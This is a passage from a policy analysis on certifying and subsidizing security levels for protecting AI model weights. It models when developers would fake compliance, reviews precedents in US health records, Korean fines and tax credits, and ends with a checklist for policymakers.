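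Inspectors can physically measure some controls. If a developer says that no more than one megabyte a second can leave a weight enclave, an inspector can connect a meter and try to send more. Faking the result would be harder than tidying up a policy document, although the test would miss a cable that the inspector doesn't know exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes inspections of data centers, interviews and whistleblower programs to check whether countries keep agreements about AI. Scher and Thiergart think most of these ideas would also work for domestic rules. An employee with whistleblower protection is probably the best source on whether practices change when the inspectors leave.

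| Check | What a good result shows | How a developer could prepare for the check alone | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack exercise | A team of this size and skill did not get the file in this period | Rehearse with the same team; protect the dummy file better than the weights | An outside body picks the team and date; the team compares access logs |
| Government search for intruders | The agency found no trace of tools it knows about | Delete logs or keep them only briefly | Require long storage of logs outside the developer's control |
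| Physical inspection | The controls existed on the day and in the places visited | Tidy up; move copies elsewhere beforehand | No notice; trace where every copy of the weights went in the past year |
| Measured limit on outgoing data | Nobody can remove the weights quickly through this connection | Loosen the limit afterward | A sealed meter that records all year |
| Interviews and protected whistleblowers | No employee reported a gap between the rules and daily practice | Coach staff; threaten those who talk | Confidential interviews with staff whom the inspector selects |

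All these checks depend on scope, as with ordinary certificates. An assessor should start from a list of every place the weights have been, including backups, compressed versions and copies at cloud providers and customers, and have the power to add to it.

### The case for certified levels

Certified security levels would force AI developers to say which attackers they claim to stop. ISO 27001 lets a firm decide which risks to accept, and the EU's code also lets AI developers choose their own security goals. Leaving these choices to the firm works when it bears the loss. Mitch and colleagues argue that firms have too little reason to invest in security when a failure harms the public more than the firm. If thieves used a stolen model for cyberattacks or weapons research, most victims would not be the developer's customers or shareholders.

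There are too few leading AI developers to test statistically whether certification predicts fewer breaches, but the small number makes thorough assessment easier. Assessors could spend months at each firm, which the roughly 110 assessor organizations in the CMMC scheme could not do for tens of thousands of contractors. If the law required every leading developer to take part, there would also be no selection bias from careful firms being more likely to volunteer.

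Certification could also lead developers to start multi-year work sooner. Thiergart and colleagues point out that developers must influence chip designs and plan secure buildings long before they need them. A defined level gives suppliers and lenders a specification to work from. Even if developers can't reach the top level, outside checks would probably uncover ordinary failures like Anthropic's open contractor access sooner than a tip from a stranger would.

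The form of the scheme would matter. Mitch and colleagues compared four options and rated the security that each would achieve:

- high for standards that the government enforces
- medium for authorization to sell AI to federal agencies
- medium-low for certification run by the industry
- low for self-regulation with some government help

Their government-enforced model includes independent penetration tests by the government and aims to protect against attacks by states. The industry model relies on incident reports, vulnerability scans and audits. The ratings are informed judgments. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which existing regime gives the best security, because there is too little public data on how well the covered firms perform.

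### The case against them

The main objection to a label such as "SL4" is that it describes an outcome nobody has tested. Readers will take it to mean that the developer can stop foreign intelligence services, when the assessor has only confirmed a list of controls that experts dispute. A minister or board might then approve a more dangerous model, or share secrets with the developer, because of the label. It would be safer to report the level as "unknown".

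A developer's systems can also stop meeting a security level without changing, because attackers become more capable. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, and an estimate that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If criminals can use AI to do what only states could do before, a system that met the definition of SL3 at its audit may not meet it a year later. A three-year certification term, like that of ISO 27001, would be far too long.

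Detailed criteria can draw effort away from real weaknesses, because a security team that must document hundreds of controls has less time to look for a forgotten copy of the weights. The extreme measures required at the highest levels also slow research, which gives developers a strong incentive to meet them only on paper, by keeping their most valuable model just below the threshold or defining the weight enclave narrowly. Publishing a full report of what failed would help attackers, but outsiders can't check a pass mark published without details.

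Finding independent assessors would be difficult. Few people have experience defending against intelligence services, and many of them work for the developers or sell services to them. OpenAI's security chief and several Anthropic employees contributed to the SL5 draft. Their expertise makes the draft more practical, but the firms that have to meet a standard should not have final approval of it.

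These objections are much stronger for SL4 and SL5 than for the lower levels. For SL1 to SL3, experts mostly agree on the controls, private teams can imitate the attackers, and some evidence from ordinary firms suggests that the basic measures work. A certificate at these levels could be informative if it covers every copy of the weights and the developer did not choose its own testers. At SL4 and SL5, an assessor can honestly certify that certain controls are in place and that a certain team failed to break in, but not that the system would stop a state attacker.

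A certificate could describe the test instead of giving a security level. For example, it might say that in October 2027 a team of ten, starting with an employee's login, spent three months trying to copy a dummy model and failed, and that nobody tested bribery or tampering with chips. A reader could then judge how closely the test matched the attacker they are worried about and see when the result was out of date.

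## Deciding whether a certificate can carry a subsidy

Even a reliable certificate becomes less reliable when a government pays firms to hold it, because the payment changes which firms apply and what they do to pass. Most of the evidence on certificates comes from schemes in which a firm gained some contracts or a line on its website. That evidence may not apply to a certificate worth tens of millions of dollars to an AI developer.

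### How payment changes who applies

In the earlier example of 4,000 firms, careful firms had a breach rate of 1 percent a year and careless ones 3 percent, and 800 of the 1,000 certified firms were careful. Now suppose the government starts paying certified firms, the certificate still does nothing to prevent breaches, and 600 careless firms get certified for the money. Half of the 1,600 certified firms are now careless, so the group's breach rate rises from 1.4 to 2 percent. The rate among the other 2,400 firms falls from 2.3 to about 2.2 percent because those 600 careless firms have left that group. The relative risk for certified firms rises from 0.6 to 0.92, and there are still 84 breaches a year.

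This is a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical patterns tend to break down once policy relies on them. The pattern broke down even though no firm in the example became less safe and no assessor became more lenient. A minister who had read that certified firms suffer 40 percent fewer breaches would have had the correct figure, but would still have been wrong to subsidize certification because of it.

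The subsidy would have been worthwhile if it had turned careless firms into careful ones. If all 600 newly certified firms had improved, there would be 12 fewer breaches a year. Past breach rates can't predict whether a subsidy will have this effect, because they come from firms that got certified without one.

### When real protection pays better than compliance on paper

An AI developer that wants the subsidy can protect its model weights properly, or it can comply only on paper, doing just enough to pass the assessment. Let C be the cost of real protection and K the cost of compliance on paper. Real protection also brings the developer a private benefit B, such as fewer disruptions and more trust from customers. The subsidy is S, the penalty for complying only on paper is F, and q is the chance of getting caught doing so. Assume that a developer that gets caught also loses the subsidy.

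With real protection, the developer ends up with S + B − C. With compliance on paper, it keeps the subsidy with probability 1 − q and pays the penalty with probability q, so on average it ends up with (1 − q)S − qF − K. Real protection pays at least as well when

S + B − C ≥ (1 − q)S − qF − K

which rearranges to

q ≥ (C − K − B) / (S + F)

The numerator is what the developer saves by faking, and the denominator is what it loses if caught. Suppose that, in millions of dollars, C is 100, K is 5, B is 35, S is 70 and F is 50. Faking saves $60 million and getting caught costs $120 million, so the chance of detection has to be at least 50 percent. Without the penalty, it has to be at least 60/70, or about 86 percent.

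Real protection must also pay better than not applying, which requires a subsidy of at least C − B, or $65 million. A $60 million subsidy would attract only fakers, because an honest developer would lose $5 million by taking part, while one that complied only on paper would come out ahead if the chance of detection was below 50 percent.

The required chance of detection also depends on how easily the government can get its money back.

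| What happens when the government catches a faker | Average loss to the developer ($ million) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| It loses the subsidy and pays the penalty | 120 | 50% |
| It loses the subsidy but pays no penalty | 70 | 86% |
| It keeps the subsidy and pays the penalty | 50 | More than 100%, so impossible |
| The government must sue for both and wins half the time | 60 | 100% |
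| The government withholds the subsidy until after testing, but must sue for the penalty and wins half the time | 95 | 63% |

Withholding the money helps because the government doesn't need to win a lawsuit to avoid paying. But the developer has to finance the work in the meantime. At 10 percent interest, waiting a year for $70 million costs $7 million, which would turn the honest developer's $5 million gain into a loss. The subsidy would have to be slightly larger to make up for this.

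If a government relied on breaches to expose paper compliance, q would be very low. If 3 percent of developers with paper protection lost their weights during the subsidy period and every theft was discovered, S + F would have to be $2 billion. If half the thefts went undiscovered, it would have to be $4 billion. Someone therefore has to check for paper compliance before a breach happens.

Repeated tests raise the chance of detection. If one surprise test catches a faker 30 percent of the time, two independent tests catch it 1 − 0.7² = 51 percent of the time, just enough for the basic example. Without the penalty, the example would need six tests. In practice the tests would not be fully independent, because a second team may miss the same copy of the weights that the first team overlooked.

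Tests also sometimes fail honest developers. If the chance of that is r, the condition becomes q − r ≥ (C − K − B) / (S + F). With r at 10 percent, q has to be at least 60 percent. An honest developer that takes part now loses $7 million on average instead of gaining $5 million, so the subsidy has to rise to about $78 million to keep that developer in the scheme.

The government could estimate q, the chance that assessors catch a system that complies only on paper, by asking volunteers to set up such systems and sending assessors who don't know which ones they are. If the assessors caught 5 out of 10, the best estimate would be 50 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 19 to 81 percent. For the penalty to be large enough at the low end of that range, it would have to be about $250 million instead of $50 million.

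### The cost of each newly protected firm

Some of the money goes to firms that remain unprotected, and some to firms that would have protected themselves without it. If those groups make up shares u and a of the firms that get paid, the cost per newly protected firm is

S / (1 − u − a)

Suppose ten developers each receive $70 million. Three comply only on paper, four would have done the work anyway, and three do the work because of the subsidy. The government has spent $700 million to protect three more developers, or about $233 million each, which is more than twice what the protection costs. If surprise tests costing $10 million per developer got the three that complied only on paper to do the work, the total would be $800 million for six newly protected developers, or about $133 million each.

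Testing doesn't reduce the subsidy paid to the four developers that would have acted anyway. This group may be large in practice, since Cyber Essentials users told DSIT's evaluators that they would very likely have put the controls in place without the certificate. The government could limit the waste by having outsiders assess every developer before it announces the subsidy, then paying only for improvements.

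### US payments to hospitals

The closest large precedent is the American program that paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic health records, which IEET, a technology ethics institute, put at $27 billion. According to Bluesight's *Meaningful Use Security Risk Assessments and HIPAA*, payments went up to $44,000 through Medicare and $63,750 through Medicaid, and providers that did not take part faced penalties from 2015. Those limits applied to individual clinicians, and hospitals could get much more.

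To qualify, providers had to attest to "meaningful use" of their new systems. For individual clinicians, the security requirement was a yes-or-no question, according to *Protect Electronic Health Information*, a guide from the software vendor SOAPware. Answering yes meant attesting that they had carried out or reviewed a security risk analysis, installed updates as necessary and corrected the weaknesses they found. Falsely answering yes cost almost nothing, so K was close to zero.

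The penalty was also hard to impose. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a whistleblower's lawsuit against Kettering Health System in Ohio, finding that individual breaches of patient records did not necessarily make Kettering's attestation false (McNeil 2016, *EHR security breach does not constitute false Meaningful Use attestation*). The ruling is fair to careful hospitals that get unlucky, but it means the government can't rely on a breach alone to recover its money.

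Even so, attestation seems to have done some good. Researchers matched hospitals that attested to the first stage of meaningful use with similar ones that did not, and compared changes in their breaches. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation had no link with malicious breaches by insiders.

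The early drop in outside breaches suggests that a weakly checked subsidy can produce more than paperwork. The lack of further progress could mean that hospitals stopped trying once they had attested, or that the comparison hospitals caught up. The early rise in accidental breaches might come from staff learning to use new systems, or from better detection. Attestation and payment came together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the security analysis.

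In an earlier study of 243 hospitals, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) found a weaker link between compliance and security. They concluded that compliance did not affect actual security at hospitals with mature security operations. Hospitals rated their own compliance, so the result may partly reflect hospitals that overrated themselves. If the finding also holds for leading AI developers, which have large security teams, certification would add little to their security.

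The program also increased the risk that providers were supposed to manage. *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches* (2019) found that adopting electronic records made a breach of patient information about three times as likely. Public support for AI data centers could have a similar effect. If a developer keeps model weights at two sites, each with a 2 percent yearly risk of theft, the total risk is about 4 percent. If a subsidy halves the risk per site but pays for two more sites, the total is still about 4 percent.

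### Korea's discounts on fines

South Korea has rewarded certified firms with smaller fines. According to Asia Business Daily, a company's efforts to protect personal data could reduce one of the amounts used to calculate a fine by up to 50 percent, and an ISMS-P certificate counted in the company's favor. *'ISMS-P 유지' KT···개보위 과징금 감경 요소 되나* (김, 2026) reports that PIPC had earlier reduced fines for Woori Card, a credit card company, and for Coupang because they held certificates. SK Telecom did not qualify because its certificate covered only customer services.

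The relief can be worth more than the $70 million subsidy in the example. Coupang's fine for the 2025 leak was about 423 billion won ($315 million, according to The Korea Times), so halving a fine that size would save about $158 million.

Discounts on fines are worth most to the firms most likely to be fined. Suppose every breach leads to a fine of 100 billion won, which a certificate cuts in half. A careful firm with a breach rate of 1 percent a year would save an average of 0.5 billion won a year, while a careless firm with a rate of 3 percent would save 1.5 billion. The discount also gives careless firms less reason to improve. Becoming careful would cut such a firm's expected fines by 2 billion won a year without the discount, but by only 1 billion with it.

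The number of ISMS-P certificates issued each year rose from 69 in 2019 to 278 in 2023, and the discount is only one possible reason. Nobody seems to have measured whether the discount reduced breaches.

The government has since raised fines and made discounts harder to get. According to 차 (2026), in *쿠팡 개인정보유출 후폭풍…'매출 10%' 징벌적 과징금 도입계기*, rules that took effect in May 2026 restrict discounts for "very serious" violations but do not apply to Coupang's leak, which came earlier. Since September 11, fines for the worst cases can reach 10 percent of revenue, up from 3 percent. Financial News' *Severe Fine of 10% of Total Revenue for Leaks* (2026) explains that companies that had already invested in protection can get up to 40 percent off the base amount.

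To get the new discount, a company has to document its budgets, staffing and checks for the three years before the violation, and it gets no discount if it acted intentionally or with gross negligence. 최 (2026), in *개보위 "예산·인력·점검 투자 입증시 과징금 최대 40% 감경"*, also reports an official saying that general security spending not directly connected to personal data is unlikely to count.

Faking three years of records is harder than tidying up for a few weeks before an audit, but the records mostly show effort and spending. According to Shin & Kim (2026), the plan that preceded the new rules gave a security investment ratio above the industry average as an example of what would earn relief. A firm that overpays for its tools could meet that test while an efficient firm with better protection fails it. If many firms spend more to beat the average, the average rises whether or not the extra spending is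 useful.

PIPC is running a guidance period until the end of 2027, so it will take years to see whether the new system prevents breaches.

### Free insurance and tax credits

The insurance that comes with Cyber Essentials is a much smaller reward. Users gave it 6.6 out of 10 for value in DSIT's evaluation, and 35 percent said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, the most common main reason. Firms rarely have reason to put much effort into faking compliance for a free policy, so even if the certificate is partly responsible for the low rate of claims among certified firms, that rate doesn't show how the scheme would perform with a large payment attached.

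Insurers' incentive to check the certificate is worth copying. They pay for breaches at the firms they cover, so they have a financial reason to notice when the certificate stops predicting claims. A government that subsidizes an AI developer might never learn of a theft, so it lacks this feedback.

Maryland's tax credits pay for purchases rather than certificates. Companies with 50 or fewer employees can get back 50 percent of what they spend on cybersecurity products and services bought from approved Maryland sellers, according to AAEDC's *About Government Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance*. Another credit covers security clearances and the construction of rooms for secret information. The state caps it at $2 million a year across all applicants and excludes firms with more than 500 employees, according to Maryland Department of Commerce's *Employer Security Clearance Costs Tax Credit*.

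These credits avoid one problem with paying for certificates, because a firm has to buy something before it can collect. But a credit has to be large enough to change the firm's decision. With C at $100 million and B at $35 million, a 50 percent credit would leave a developer $15 million short, and the work would need a 65 percent credit to be worthwhile. A firm may also make poor use of what it buys, as Target did when its staff did not act on alarms from its security software. There seem to be no figures on breaches for either Maryland credit.

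A draft bill in Congress would have paid for certification more directly, by offering firms with 50 or fewer employees a tax credit of up to $50,000 for the cost of CMMC, according to Federal News Network's *DoD, Hill eye CMMC tax credit for smaller defense contractors*. That is about 42 percent of the defense department's highest estimate for an assessment, and 8 percent of the $593,800 that the Small Business Administration expects a small firm to spend. In 2025 the bill's sponsor, Fitzgerald, asked only for a report on which tax credits and other federal aid small firms could already use for assessments, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*.

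### Public support for AI data centers

Several American proposals would offer public support in exchange for better AI security. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes regions where the government would speed up permits and unlock financing for new power plants, so that companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, AI and computing firms would have to make security commitments. The argument is that developers who pay for protection against nation-states currently fall behind competitors who don't, and public support would make up for this.

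American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) pairs faster power permits with federal minimum standards for physical and cyber security at data centers. It estimates that, on top of current plans, the country needs at least $500 billion for computing and power generation by 2030 and $2 billion for defenses. At that ratio, a $10 billion data center would need about $40 million in extra defenses, and getting a permit a few months sooner could easily be worth more than that. But the report is mainly about keeping data centers running, and protecting model weights from an intelligence service could cost far more.

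The US government already attaches conditions to its help. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026) describes an arrangement in which large technology companies get faster permits and access to federal land while paying for their own power and grid upgrades. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI data centers at federal sites listed security among its aims. An official quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) said the most powerful models should be "trained and stored securely" in the United States. None of these plans seems to require a certified security level for support.

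Permits are also a poor reward for security, because the government can hardly revoke them. Once a data center is running, closing it over a failed test would hurt its customers and workers as well as the developer. The developer would in effect keep the subsidy, which is the case in the table where even certain detection would not help. Yearly leases on federal land or loans paid out in stages would be better. Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* reports that large projects can already get government-backed loans, grants and tax credits.

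The alternative is to require security without paying for it. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes bills by Senator Warner that would place frontier models and their data centers under mandatory federal oversight. One would give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. Under a pure mandate S is zero, so with a 50 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be $120 million to make real protection pay better than faking. The deterrent would be the same as in the basic example, at no cost to the public and without paying developers that would have acted anyway.

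The best argument for a subsidy is that the public gets most of the benefit of preventing the theft of dangerous models, so it is reasonable for it to share the cost. A subsidy might also win cooperation sooner than a law that developers oppose. But a government that expects to pass a mandate within a year or two has little reason to pay first, since some developers would then delay the work until the money arrived.

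### Three bases for payment

Paying for the certificate alone can work when a firm saves little by faking compliance. At SL1 and SL2, the controls are fairly cheap and mostly benefit the firm itself. Suppose a data-labeling contractor can spend $400,000 on real controls that are worth $300,000 to it, or $50,000 on paper compliance. The real controls have a net cost of $100,000, so faking saves $50,000. If the subsidy is $150,000 and the only consequence of being caught is losing it, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to cancel that saving. Contractors like this are better candidates for support than the leading developers, most of which probably meet these levels already. Contractor access was also behind the unauthorized use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

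At SL3 a developer would save more by faking compliance, so the government should combine the certificate with surprise tests. The assessor would make the developer list every copy of its weights, some of which a testing team might not find by itself. The tests would catch controls that lapsed after the assessment. In the basic example, the government could pay $20 million on certification and hold back the other $50 million until after two surprise attack exercises. This is the most promising use of a subsidy, because private teams can imitate SL3 attackers reasonably well.

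If the government pays for test results alone, the developer chooses its own methods, does no paperwork, and earns nothing for satisfying a checklist. But a team that tests only the copies of the weights it knows about could pass a developer that has left another copy on a laptop. Honest developers would also need a larger subsidy to cover the risk of failing by bad luck. Test results alone are best for narrow claims that someone can measure continuously. For example, the government could pay a developer for each year in which a sealed meter shows that no more than one megabyte a second left the building where it keeps the weights.

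None of the three can justify a subsidy for SL4 or SL5 as a whole, because no available test comes close to simulating a top-priority operation by a state. The government could still pay part of the cost of specific items, such as secure buildings, suitable chips and staff vetting, and have its own inspectors confirm that they exist and work.

| Basis for payment | Levels it could work for | Main way to lose money |
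|---|---|---|
| Certificate alone | SL1 and SL2, for small firms and contractors | Firms comply on paper or would have met the level anyway |
| Certificate plus surprise tests | SL3 | The developer hides a copy from both the assessor and the testers |
| Test results alone | Single measurable claims, mostly at SL3 and SL4 | Weaknesses outside the test; honest developers stay away |
| Share of the cost of specific items | SL4 and SL5 | The developer buys the equipment and uses it badly |

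Leading developers need the least help at the levels that are easiest to verify, which is a problem for policy. If the essay that puts them at about SL3 is right, a subsidy for SL3 would mostly reward work they have already done. It would do more for smaller developers that hold powerful models, and for cloud providers and contractors that handle other companies' weights.

### Checklist for the decision

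1. **Name the attacker.** If the money is meant to stop a foreign intelligence service, pay for specific items, not for a certified level.
2. **Find out who already meets the standard.** Have outsiders assess every likely applicant before announcing the subsidy, and pay only for improvements.
3. **Estimate C, K and B.** Developers have a reason to exaggerate the cost of protection, so use audited bills from firms that have already done the work.
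4. **Check that S is at least C − B.** If it is smaller, honest firms will stay out and fakers may not.
5. **Measure the chance of detection.** Send assessors to systems that comply only on paper, count how many they catch, and use the low end of the estimate. If it is below (C − K − B) / (S + F), add tests, raise the penalty or don't pay.
6. **Keep most of the money until after the tests.** If the government would have to sue to get it back, assume that it will sometimes lose.
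7. **Take the choice of assessor away from the applicant.** The government should also set the dates of the tests.
8. **Count the new targets.** If the support pays for more data centers, compare the total risk of theft before and after, not the risk per site.
9. **Set an end date and a failure threshold in advance.** For example, the government could stop paying if testers copy the dummy file at more than a quarter of certified developers.
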